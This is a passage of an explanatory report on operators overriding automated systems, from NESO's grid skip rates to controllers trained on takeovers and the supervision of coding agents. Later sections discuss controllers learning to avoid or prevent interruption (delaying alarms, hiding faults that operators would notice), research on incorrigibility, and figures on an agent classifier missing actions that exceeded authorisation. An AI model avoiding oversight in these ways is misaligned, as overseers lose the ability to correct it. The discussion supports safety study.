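NESO publishes a Post System Action rate, which divides the skipped volume by the volume accepted to balance supply and demand. Its All Balancing Mechanism rate divides the same skipped volume by the total volume accepted, including for network constraints. If the control room in the example also accepted five megawatt-hours to relieve a constraint, the Post System Action rate would still be 40 per cent (2/5), but the All Balancing Mechanism rate would be 20 per cent (2/10).

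In its December 2024 report, NESO gave All Balancing Mechanism skip rates of 20 to 25 per cent for offers and 25 to 30 per cent for bids. The Post System Action rates were 46 and 51 per cent, and for batteries alone they were 81 and 77 per cent. The different dates may explain part of the gap, because the lower figures covered five days in November and the higher ones covered January to July. *Skip rates*, NESO's main web page on the subject, describes Post System Action skips as far less common, but NESO's guide states that the skipped volume is the same.

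NESO uses the Post System Action rate at stage 5 for its target. This rate is a better guide to the balancing engineers' choices than the All Balancing Mechanism rate, which can fall merely because a windy month requires more action on constraints.

### Inferring overrides from prices

A skip can happen without an override, and an override without a skip. If the software advises using a more expensive unit and the engineer accepts, the engineer has caused a skip without overriding anything. If the engineer instead rejects that advice and picks a cheaper unit, that is an override but doesn't cause a skip.

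The software can produce skips even when it works as designed. NESO gives the example of a power station that offers a low price for one half-hour but needs time to raise and lower its output. Using it may give the lowest total cost, even though some of its energy falls in the neighbouring half-hours, when the station's price is higher. The skip rate is calculated separately for each five-minute period, so using that energy counts as skipping a cheaper unit.

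Dispatch zones have a similar effect. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* explains that NESO divides units into groups such as North, South, Wind, Battery and Pumped Storage, partly to share out the work and partly to suit its dispatch algorithm. Even if the engineers for two zones both follow the advice exactly, one might accept an expensive gas plant while a cheaper battery in the other zone goes unused.

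The engineers' own reasons would help to separate these cases, but NESO does not record them centrally, according to a project description from the Energy Networks Association. The project's researchers planned to train models to predict the control room's instructions and then examine which factors most affected the predictions. They acknowledged that this method was indirect, but considered more direct ones impractical because of the number of instructions. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, puts the total for June 2026 at over 200,000 actions, or about one every 13 seconds.

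In Britain, a program assigned the reason codes afterwards. It labelled an action "Frequency" if the unit changed its output by more than 30 megawatts, reached the new level within five minutes and stayed there for less than five minutes. It used "Zonal Management" if the cheaper alternative belonged to another desk. These codes mostly described the instruction itself, whereas California's could identify the written procedure an operator was following. LCP Delta found that "Zonal Management" could mean either that there was a sound reason to balance a zone separately or that desks had communicated poorly.

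### The root-cause analysis

NESO's own investigation of why skips happen ended in April 2026. Workshops and an initial look at the data had produced 38 hypotheses. According to NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, analysts investigated 25 hypotheses, using more than 70 variables and comparing more than 8,000 combinations of causal models. They looked for correlations, tested whether changes in one quantity tended to precede changes in skips, and estimated what would have happened under other conditions.

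They rated each effect as weak, moderate or strong, using these thresholds.

| Measure | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the skip rate | Under 0.5% | 0.5–2% | Over 2% |
| Share of skipped or out-of-order volume affected | Under 1% | 1–5% | Over 5% |
| Correlation | Under 0.3 | 0.3–0.7 | Over 0.7 |

A factor can therefore count as strong even if it affects only 6 per cent of the volume and leaves the other 94 per cent unexplained. The analysts also had to use judgement when the measures disagreed.

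Three factors received a strong rating:

- **Mandatory frequency response.** Units that respond automatically to frequency need room to move up or down. Suppose that offer 3 in the example came from a unit providing this service, and that the control room accepted offer 9 only to put another unit in position for it. Stage 6 removes both. The requirement falls to four megawatt-hours, only offer 4 counts as skipped, and the rate drops from 40 to 25 per cent, although the control room has done nothing differently.
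- **Reserve contracts.** NESO pays some units to keep capacity ready for sudden shortages or surpluses. An engineer who leaves that capacity unused is doing what the contract is for, but the method counted it as skipped.
- **Dispatch by zone.** Accepting a dearer unit in one zone left cheaper units unused in another.

The frequency and reserve findings are mainly about how NESO measures skips, while the zone finding is about how it organises dispatch. The software's dispatch advice, failures of the communication links to units, and keeping spare capacity before the evening peak each had a moderate effect. For spare capacity, the relationship was clear for some units. Keeping it resembles Californian operators' practice of adding megawatts to the forecast.

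Individual operators' discretion had a weak effect on skips. Total experience was also weakly related to skips, but the relationship was moderate for people with few shifts in the data. NESO says these findings have "clear limitations".

### Reasons for caution about the ratings

With so many comparisons, some relationships will appear by chance, as in the formaldehyde plant experiments. If all 8,000 were separate tests at the 5 per cent level, there would be about 400. NESO also changed some ratings during the work. In January 2026, it rated the effect of creating extra reserve as moderate, but by April it considered the correlation probably spurious. Its rating for the effect of replacing curtailed wind power rose from weak, with a note to "reject and move on", to moderate. The model that combined many variables was inconclusive.

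The result for engineers with few shifts could also be partly chance. Suppose skip rates vary by about 10 percentage points between shifts for reasons an engineer can't control. An average over four shifts will typically be about 5 points from that engineer's long-run rate, compared with about 1 point over 100 shifts. Engineers with few shifts will therefore tend to have unusually high or low rates even if they work just like their colleagues, so the finding is weak evidence that new engineers override more.

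Traders, investors and operators told LCP Delta that engineers favoured large units because these were simpler to dispatch. The weak rating for individual discretion also does not rule out this complaint from battery owners, because comparing engineers with one another would not reveal any habit they all share. NESO had listed a related hypothesis, that instructing many small units by hand takes longer than instructing a few large ones, but did not rate it separately in its April summary.

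NESO was also studying its own decisions, and market participants had already questioned whether it could judge them impartially. It has an obvious interest in finding that the measure is at fault. It brought in outside consultants and publishes much of its data, but it keeps the constraint data private, so outsiders can't fully reproduce stage 2. Still, the argument about frequency response rests on a service that units do provide, and the finding about zones is unflattering to NESO.

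### Changes in the control room

In December 2023 the grid operator introduced the Open Balancing Platform, software that can send hundreds of instructions to batteries and small units with one command. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the average daily volume dispatched from batteries rose by 425 per cent and the number of instructions by 1,347 per cent. LCP Delta found that the stage 5 skip rate for battery offers fell from 92 per cent in 2023 to 81 per cent in early 2024. Across all technologies, the rate fell only from 48 to 46 per cent for offers and rose from 50 to 51 per cent for bids. Batch dispatch may have helped batteries without making the control room's choices much cheaper overall.

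Engineers also did not know how much energy each battery could deliver, although the owners did. A rule limited instructions to batteries to 15 minutes, later extended to 30. This limit did not reflect that a 50-megawatt battery holding 100 megawatt-hours, for example, could run for two hours. Under a change to the grid code, owners now declare the energy they can deliver or absorb, after setting aside what they need for other contracts. NESO phased this in during 2026, with a deadline of 5 November.

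NESO assigned a dispatch engineer to batteries around the clock and introduced a tool that displays skips in near real time and suggests which units to instruct next. According to NESO, another feature lets engineers select many units from a list in price order and dispatch them together. Engineers still choose the units, but these changes remove much of the effort that made one large gas plant more convenient than twenty batteries.

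### The fall in 2025 and the figures for 2026

The Post System Action rate fell from 43 per cent in January 2025 to 32 per cent in December. NESO's *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (2026) compares the first five months of each year.

| | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 43% | 41% | 38% | 42% | 39% |
| 2026 | 31% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 30% |

Comparing the same months removes most of the seasonal effect, so the improvement is probably real. The new exclusion for frequency response is unlikely to explain the improvement, because it applies only at stage 6 and the headline figures appear to use stage 5.

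The fall cannot be credited to any single reform. Dyke attributes it to the cumulative effect of many improvements. The software updates, extra staff, better forecasts and monitoring tool arrived over the same months, and NESO did not keep any part of the control room on the old system for comparison. The number of batteries and the contracts they held were also changing. In California, manual orders under two procedures almost stopped overnight when the rules changed, whereas Britain's decline was gradual.

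*Skip Rate Reduction Target* (Dyke, 2026) sets a target for the skip rate of 30 per cent on average from January to June 2026. The simple average for the first five months was 30.2 per cent. NESO estimates that the lowest achievable rate is at least 21 per cent, though it calls its analysis simplified and the data limited.

NESO reported a combined rate of 39 per cent for July 2026. This might be a real deterioration, but NESO had planned to start using the new battery data in the calculation on 25 June and to make further changes over the summer, so the July figure is a poor basis for judging whether the earlier gains lasted.

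Reports on battery skip rates also conflict. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* reports a fall from 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 38 per cent in the first half of 2026. In September 2026, the market analysts Modo Energy reported the opposite trend in *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026*. Both could be right if the rate rose during 2026 but started well below its 2025 level.

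### What skips cost, and when they save money

NESO estimates that skips cost about £2.9 million a month in 2025, or 3.5 per cent of what it spent on balancing energy in this market. To get this figure, it compared the cost of the units it accepted with the cost of the cheapest ones available at stage 6. LCP Delta (2025) repeated the calculation for January to September and got exactly the same results.

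The estimate is probably too high for the skips it covers. It assumes perfect foresight and lets a battery discharge in one period without having less energy in the next. Limiting batteries to one full cycle a day lowers the estimated cost by about a quarter. But the estimate leaves out actions taken for the network, which LCP Delta thinks NESO should eventually include.

Passing over the cheapest unit can save money at a constraint. Suppose that a line out of a windy region is full, and a battery behind it is due to discharge one megawatt-hour. NESO can pay £20 to hold back the battery or £50 to reduce a wind farm's output. If NESO holds back the battery, the battery keeps its energy and is due to discharge again in the next hour, so NESO has to pay again. Over a four-hour constraint, this costs £80. Reducing the wind farm's output costs £50 in total, because the battery discharges in the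 first hour and is then empty.

This cycle, called repetitive re-trading, was mainly a problem with pumped storage until the number of batteries grew, according to Critchley (2026), in *UK*. NESO calls it a rational response to the incentives and estimates that it added between £58.2 million and £97.9 million to balancing costs in 2025. That is more than the roughly £35 million a year NESO attributes to skips, although the two estimates cover different parts of the market.

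Engineers sometimes pass over storage to avoid these repeated payments, and NESO records their decisions as skips. Following strict price order would eliminate such skips, but NESO's *storage behind constraints industry update webinar slides* point out that doing so would ignore the effect on later periods. NESO warns that a lower skip rate does not guarantee a lower cost. An engineer who tries to lower the skip rate shown on the monitor could therefore make the wrong choice in these cases.

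NESO also found that engineers handled these cases inconsistently, which left battery owners unsure what to expect. One option on its shortlist is a rule to turn down generation before storage when a constraint limits exports from a region. The rule would standardise a decision that now depends on the engineer, much as California wrote its operators' repeated orders into the market software. The Electricity Storage Network warns in Regen's *ESN response to NESO feedback request on repetitive retrading options* (2026) that developing this reform separately from other market changes could undermine investors' confidence. NESO's consultation on the options closed on 26 November 2026.

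## Training controllers on operators' interventions

In California, engineers read the record of manual dispatches and rewrote the software themselves. An algorithm can also learn from such records directly. It can copy operators' usual actions, infer the priorities behind them, imitate what operators do when they take over, or treat each takeover as a sign that the controller made a mistake.

Plants already have much of the data needed for this training. Amazu and colleagues note that control systems log operators' manual interventions but that companies rarely analyse the logs. One reason is that engineers set up the logs for other purposes. At a gas company, the way the data was recorded made it hard to extract useful measures of behaviour.

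### Mining logs for usual responses

*Identifying procedural automation opportunities in the process industry using pattern mining* (van der Hoorn, 2023) describes a search at Shell's Rotterdam site for alarms that operators nearly always handle the same way. The method uses a log of alarms and operator actions, and drawings of how the equipment is connected. For each alarm, it picks out the relevant instruments using the drawings and a statistical test. It then collects what operators did for up to 12 hours after the alarm and searches for sequences that recur in at least 8 per cent of cases.

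The method also merges sequences that differ by a single step, because operators may do the same things in a different order. For one alarm, the most common response occurred in 19 of the 103 cases and three nearly identical ones occurred in another 32, about half of the cases in total.

Van der Hoorn tested the method on ten alarms whose correct response was known. The most frequent response was correct for eight of them and included an extra action for the ninth. For the tenth, operators usually just muted the alarm and gave the correct response in only 10 per cent of cases. Muting may have been sensible if the alarm was often false, but a program that copied the most frequent response would mute it every time.

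The method then ranked the plant's 400 most frequent alarms by how predictable the operators' response was, how often the alarm occurred and how urgent it was. Shell's staff reviewed the top ten and accepted two as candidates for automation. Three already belonged to automated procedures, and two had consequences too minor to justify the work. The other three involved distillation columns, for which staff thought MPC more suitable.

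One of the two accepted alarms concerned high pressure at a compressor. The documented response at the plant was to use certain pressure controllers, but operators nearly always adjusted a flow instead. Engineers can therefore mine logs to find where practice differs from written procedures. Van der Hoorn recommended further study of when operators choose each action before anyone automated the response.

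Hu, Al-Dabbagh and colleagues, in *Extraction and Graphical Representation of Operator Responses to Multivariate Alarms*, used a simpler measure of whether event B depends on event A:

dependency = (AB − BA) / (AB + BA + 1)

AB is the number of times B comes directly after A in the log, and BA is the number of times A comes directly after B. If operators open a valve directly after an alarm 19 times, and the alarm never comes directly after the valve opens, the dependency is 19/20, or 0.95. Hu and colleagues applied this and related measures to an industrial log of 13,917 events and kept only the links that scored at least 0.9.

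In one pattern, operators opened a valve, which cleared a low alarm, and changed the alarm limits, which cleared two more serious alarms on the same measurement. Changing a limit can be legitimate, but a program trained to clear alarms would learn that changing limits clears them whether or not the plant is safe.

Engineers can prevent this by restricting what the program may do. *OperAItor* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs chemical processes by choosing from a short list of commands, such as changing a setpoint within its range or starting a standby pump. It can issue at most three commands at a time, and it can't change protection thresholds or bypass the safety system.

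### Inferring what operators weigh

Knowing how operators usually respond is little help in a situation that the log does not contain. An algorithm then needs information about what the operators were trying to achieve. Ordinary optimisation finds the best decision for a given objective and limits. Inverse optimisation, as the survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) explains, starts with the decisions and looks for an objective or limits that would make them the best choice, or close to it.

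*Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026) sets out the condition for a power grid:

θ · (g − g_obs) ≥ 0 for every feasible schedule g

Here θ is the list of generators' costs and g_obs is the observed schedule. The condition means no feasible schedule would have cost less. The algorithm starts with a plausible range of costs, removes those that conflict with the observed schedule, and picks the remaining ones closest to a reference estimate.

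Many sets of costs often fit the same schedule. If station A runs while station B, which could have supplied the same power, stays idle, then A is no more expensive than B, but the schedule doesn't show whether the difference is $1 or $50. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) examines when observed behaviour is enough to recover the objective of a controller that replans as it goes.

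The most detailed industrial test concerns production planners rather than control room operators. In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied a Dow plant that makes eight products in turn. They had 70 past plans, the plant's known constraints, and seven possible objectives from an interview with a planner. The objectives included low storage costs, enough stock at the start and end of each production run, regular cycles and little idle time.

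The algorithm assigns each objective a weight and looks for weights that make the planners' choices as close to optimal as possible. It does this in a loop:

1. It proposes a set of weights.
2. For each past plan, it searches for a feasible alternative that would score better under those weights.
3. It adds any such alternatives to the problem as counterexamples and revises the weights.

Dixit and colleagues trained the model on 50 plans and tested it on the other 20, repeating this with five random splits. The model with all seven objectives predicted stock levels better than one with storage costs as its only objective. The weight on storage costs came out as zero. An expert planner confirmed that planners do not calculate these costs and instead keep stock within set ranges.

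The expert rejected two of the first seven conclusions that Dixit and colleagues drew from the model. One was that planners balance idle time against stock levels. The expert said they almost never leave the plant idle on purpose. The past plans contained a few short gaps that nobody could explain, and the algorithm had lowered the weight on idle time to fit them. An algorithm trained on an override log without reasons could make similar errors, such as inferring a preference for low flow from an override made for a pump repair.

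Inverse optimisation also tends to reproduce people's errors. Suppose an operator chooses a setting that costs $10,000 a day and causes five alarms, when another would cost $9,000 and cause four. No sensible weighting makes the first setting the best, so the algorithm picks the weights that bring it closest to being the best. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, instead searches for weights that lead to a decision at least as good as the operator's on every measure, here the $9,000 setting. In tests on synthetic and real data, this method was better than existing ones at finding such improvements.

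An operator's behaviour may also reflect a limit rather than a preference. In the earlier distillation column example, the operator held the heating at 51 units to protect a condenser that the controller's model left out. An algorithm that can infer only preferences would infer that the operator dislikes heating, and might keep restricting it after the company installed a larger condenser. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) addresses the harder problem of learning both limits and preferences from decisions.

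### Learning from takeovers

In imitation learning, a controller learns to take the action a person would take in a given situation. Demonstrations by skilled people rarely include the situations that a half-trained controller creates, because skilled people rarely get into them. Takeovers help supply these examples. The controller runs until a person takes over, the person's actions are recorded, and engineers retrain the controller on them and repeat the process. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019) tested this method in *HG-DAgger* on simulated and real driving. It worked better than training on demonstrations alone.

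Most published tests of this approach involve vehicles and robot arms, where a person can usually see within seconds whether a correction worked. A refinery operator might have to wait hours to find out.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also used the moments before each takeover. Their method gives extra weight to the person's corrections and little weight to the robot's actions just before them, which probably made the takeover necessary. They reported success rates 8 per cent higher than earlier methods in simulation and 27 per cent higher on real robots.

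A learner that only copies a person will perform roughly as well as that person at best. In *Precise and dexterous robotic manipulation via human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined human corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to a numerical reward. The robots were rewarded for completing the task, not for matching the person, so they could improve on the corrections. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, they succeeded almost every time, about twice as often on average as robots trained by imitation alone.

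Another version uses only the fact that somebody took over. In *RLIF* (2023), Luo, Dong and colleagues gave the learner a reward of −1 whenever a person intervened and 0 otherwise. The learner avoids actions that tend to lead to takeovers, but it does not copy what the person did next. In their tests, this beat imitation methods, especially when the people intervening were not very skilled at the task.

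Training controllers on operators' interventions could suit the operators Bainbridge described, who may recognise trouble but lack the practice to handle it smoothly. It still requires them to step in at the right times.

### What an algorithm learns from 1,000 decisions

Suppose a controller makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of which are wrong. The operator overrides 40 of the wrong decisions and 60 of the 950 correct ones.

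| | Operator overrides | Operator does nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Controller right | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If overriding a wrong decision corrects it and overriding a correct one makes it worse, an algorithm that copies all 100 overrides learns 40 corrections and 60 mistakes. If it also treats every decision the operator left alone as correct, it keeps the 10 wrong decisions that the operator missed. The retrained controller would be wrong 70 times in 1,000, compared with 50 before.

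Under the earlier decision rule, the operator may still have acted sensibly. If each wrong decision by the controller costs $10,000 and each needless override costs $500, the operator cuts the total cost from $500,000 to $130,000. A retrained controller that copied the operator perfectly would cost the same. If engineers could remove the 60 needless overrides from the training data, the cost would fall to $100,000, and correcting the 10 hidden faults would eliminate the rest.

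A penalty for takeovers has the same problem. Of the 100 penalties, 60 would be for correct decisions, while the 10 missed faults would go unpenalized. The learner could also avoid the other 40 penalties, without improving its decisions, by making the faults that operators noticed harder to notice.

### Finding out which overrides were right

A real log contains only the table's column totals, 100 and 900, and not its rows. To tell whether an override was right, engineers need to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the operator had left the controller alone. Nobody can observe that once the operator acts, but three kinds of evidence can partly replace it.

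Engineers can check whether an override was a mistake by loading the recorded state of the plant into a simulator and letting the controller's original decision run. Suppose that 40 of 100 overrides were good and 60 were bad, and that this check classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly. Engineers would then keep 36 good overrides and 6 bad ones, so mistakes would make up about 14 per cent of the training examples instead of 60 per cent.

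But a simulator built on the same model as the controller will omit the same facts. If that model leaves out the condenser's capacity, the simulation will show that the controller was right and the operator was wrong. Filtering overrides this way would discard the ones that reveal a missing fact, which are the most valuable for training.

Engineers can rerun dispatch software without the operator's adjustment to see exactly which schedule it would have produced. They need a separate model of the grid to find out whether that schedule would have been safe.

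If reason codes in the log identify 20 of the 60 needless overrides as planned tests, engineers can remove those before training, which lowers the share of mistakes from 60 to 50 per cent. The codes can also show that retraining is the wrong remedy. If operators keep overriding a controller because of a faulty gauge, a technician should replace the gauge, because retraining may teach the controller to compensate for a fault that will later disappear.

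Reason codes can't reveal the 10 missed faults, because operators give them only for overrides. An expert who later reviewed a random tenth of the 900 cases without an override would find one of these faults on average, and none about a third of the time. If the simulator were 90 per cent accurate, it would flag about 9 of the 10 faults and 89 of the 890 correct decisions. An expert who reviewed only the flagged cases would check about as many cases as in the random sample but find about nine times as many faults.

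Reviewers should judge each decision on what the operator knew at the time, preferably before learning how it turned out. Otherwise the hindsight bias found in accident investigations will affect the training data too. In the projects at Shell and Dow, experienced staff reviewed what the algorithms proposed and rejected much of it at Shell and some of it at Dow.

### Why a learner may avoid interruption

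A controller that learns from reward may come to avoid situations in which operators intervene, even if nobody penalises takeovers directly. Suppose it can push the plant towards high or low output. High output will earn 10 units in the next step, but operators take over 60 per cent of the time and run the plant in a way that earns only 4. Low output earns 8, and nobody intervenes. If the controller learns from what actually happens, high output is worth

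0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4

and so it chooses low output. If the operators had good reasons to intervene, this is a useful lesson. If they were only running tests, the controller has learned to avoid high output for no reason. With a wider choice of actions, it might also learn to prevent the takeover itself, for example by delaying an alarm.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked when a learner would ignore interruptions. They call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as though nobody would interrupt it. The answer depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action as

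reward now + γ × value of the best action available next

where γ is the weight on the future. Because this uses the best next action, and not the one an operator imposed, high output is worth 10 and the controller continues to choose it. Another common method, Sarsa, uses the next action actually taken, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa so too.

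The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the learner can keep exploring every situation indefinitely. Interruptions may become more frequent over time, but not so quickly that the learner stops gathering uninterrupted experience. The result describes long-run behaviour and gives no guarantee for the first weeks at a real plant. It also does not apply if engineers subtract a penalty for each takeover, because the penalty then becomes part of the reward.

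Learning from interventions conflicts with the methods described above. A safely interruptible learner disregards takeovers, so it doesn't try to avoid them, but it also doesn't learn from them that high output is dangerous. Engineers who want both properties need to teach the controller about the danger another way, such as through a limit on output or a reward that reflects the damage.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, a machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The machine aims to maximise the action's value to the person, U, but is uncertain what that value is. Switching off is worth zero. If the person always decides correctly, proposing is worth

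E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the expected value. The machine therefore never loses by leaving the decision to the person, and it gains if the action might be either good or bad.

For example, a controller may estimate that an action has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 100 units and a 30 per cent chance of losing 200. Acting at once is worth 10 units on average. Letting a perfect operator decide is worth 70, because the operator blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

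The advantage shrinks if operators make mistakes. The operator in the table allows about 94 per cent of correct decisions and stops 80 per cent of wrong ones, so proposing is worth about 54 units. If the operator decided by tossing a coin, proposing would be worth 5 units, and the controller would do better to act without approval.

Confidence has a similar effect. If the controller is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 97 units and proposing it to the operator in the table is worth about 92. A controller with a wrong model may be just as sure, and then it has a reason to avoid oversight when oversight is most needed. Carey (2018) made a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showing that the incentive to accept being switched off can disappear if the designers misspecify what the machine believes or values.

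In the game, switching off is also harmless and the person knows the action's value. In a plant, a shutdown can be dangerous, and operators often lack the time to assess a proposal. For today's controllers, a more dependable safeguard is to keep the takeover switch outside the controller's reach, as *OperAItor* does with the safety system.

### Learned controllers that have run real equipment

The best-known early example is a system for cooling Google's data centres, which use pumps, chillers and cooling towers similar to those in process plants. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced it in 2016. The system recommended settings, and staff decided whether to apply them. Staff found that this took too much effort and supervision.

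DeepMind let its AI control data centre cooling directly, as it announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the system chose those that would use the least energy within safety limits. The local control system checked each instruction again before carrying it out. Operators could switch from AI control to the ordinary automatic rules at any time. Energy savings grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent within months.

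The announcement left out how often operators used this option. DeepMind had kept the system within narrower limits than the equipment allowed, which probably reduced both the savings and the need to intervene.

Later tests elsewhere produced smaller savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial sites. Some of the people behind the original project later founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for industrial cooling.

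In early 2022, the Japanese control company Yokogawa used reinforcement learning to run a distillation column for 35 days at a chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Conventional controllers had not been able to control this part of the process, so experienced operators had adjusted the valves by hand. Yokogawa's engineers trained the new controller on a simulator and checked it against past operating data before connecting it to the column.

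ENEOS Materials adopted the controller permanently in 2023, after about a year of use. Yokogawa reported that the controller used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. In 2025, Yokogawa announced that several such controllers were running part of an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

The column's valves remained connected to the plant's ordinary control system, so operators could presumably return them to manual mode. Yokogawa does not say in its announcements about the column how often they did. That figure would help show whether operators trusted the controller in difficult conditions or whether it ran for a year mainly because conditions were easy. Engineers would also need it first to train the controller on its failures.

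### AI advice for grid operators

Grid companies have been more cautious, and their current AI tools mostly advise operators or run studies for them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It presents several options instead of one recommendation, which is meant to reduce both overreliance and needless distrust. Operators keep full control because nothing happens until they choose an action and carry it out.

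This design also makes the tool harder to train on operators' choices. Rejecting a single recommendation suggests that something was wrong with it, but choosing among several options shows only a preference. Recording the operator's reason is therefore even more useful here than in an ordinary override log. In the framework that Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose, operators give feedback to the AI tool, which learns from it. The tool would also show operators patterns in their own decisions so that they can spot their biases.

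France's grid operator, RTE, is testing AI agents on network studies, in which engineers simulate what would happen if a line or power station failed. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes a plan and others run the simulations. The engineer approves the plan first and is asked for approval again when the study enters a new stage. Critical actions also require explicit human approval. The available tools should depend on the user's role, so that a control room user can't change the structure of the network model.

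In early tests, the agent completed a multi-step study of single failures on standard test networks and on full-size models of the French grid. Picault and Goubet have not yet published success rates or how often engineers changed a plan. They list measuring both the tools and the users' experience as future work.

In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on power systems, vehicles and robots, supercomputers and communication networks, and found inadequate human oversight of AI agents in all four. They argue that people can hold such systems to account only if there are tamper-evident logs and a person has a clear way to override the systems.

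### International guidance on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the US cybersecurity agency that led the list of authors, is voluntary. Its main recommendations on operator control are that companies should:

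- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions
- make sure that the process can return to conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for when it should
- include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system in their safety and emergency procedures
- keep up operators' manual skills and train them to check AI outputs against other sensors
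- log the AI system's inputs and outputs.

The agencies also warn that problems with AI in active control can escalate before operators notice them. They conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. DeepMind's and Yokogawa's controllers were not language models, so the conclusion about language models applies more directly to newer designs such as *OperAItor*.

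The advice on manual skills addresses Bainbridge's concern, but involving a person in every decision does not guarantee good decisions. The operator in the table would still miss 10 faults in every 1,000 decisions and override 60 correct ones. CISA recommends that companies learn how often an AI system raises false alarms compared with real ones, which would help operators decide when to intervene.

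The guidance is less specific about recording how operators respond. Its example of an audit trail covers the AI system's timestamps, inputs and outputs, but not whether the operator followed the advice or why. A company that wants to learn from overrides would have to record both. The guidance does recommend that logs distinguish the AI system's actions from those of human users and other machines. Without that distinction, an algorithm trained on the log could treat an earlier controller's decisions as an operator's corrections.

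## What carries over to supervising AI agents

Most AI agents act on files and databases rather than valves and pumps, and software engineers were the first to supervise them in large numbers. The companies that sell coding agents record when users approve, refuse or interrupt an action. They publish some of these figures, but they have a commercial incentive to choose ones that make their products look good.

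### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. A user who refuses permission or interrupts the agent while it works is overriding it. Turning off the permission requests is closer to a bypass, because it disables a check.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

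More trust therefore went with more overrides, the opposite of the pattern in the pasteuriser experiments. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, calls the rise in interruptions slight. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who go on to use a tool 750 times may have supervised it differently from the start.

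Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user had enough help to carry on alone (7 per cent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their requirements (5 per cent). Many interruptions are therefore not evidence that the agent made a mistake.

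Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Most permission requests are for routine commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To test how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. It also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model, the classifier, decides in place of the user. The table includes figures that Anthropic did not publish, which were calculated by subtraction.

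| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. Together they would have caught 89.6 per cent, so the testers added very little. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of those it let through, which suggests that people and auto mode tend to miss the same commands.

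Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This fits Bainbridge's point that people can't watch for rare events for long. But the testers were working on other people's code and, like the students in the simulators, had nothing to lose. An engineer guarding a real customer database might refuse considerably more than 13.6 per cent of such commands.

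The classifier does less well on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, an agent asked to clean up a proposed code change might overwrite the shared history of the code.

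The classifier also blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, 10,000 actions would produce about 8 correct blocks and 40 false ones. In a control room, operators would learn to ignore an alarm that was wrong that often. The classifier's blocks go back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task, so false blocks do not make people less attentive.

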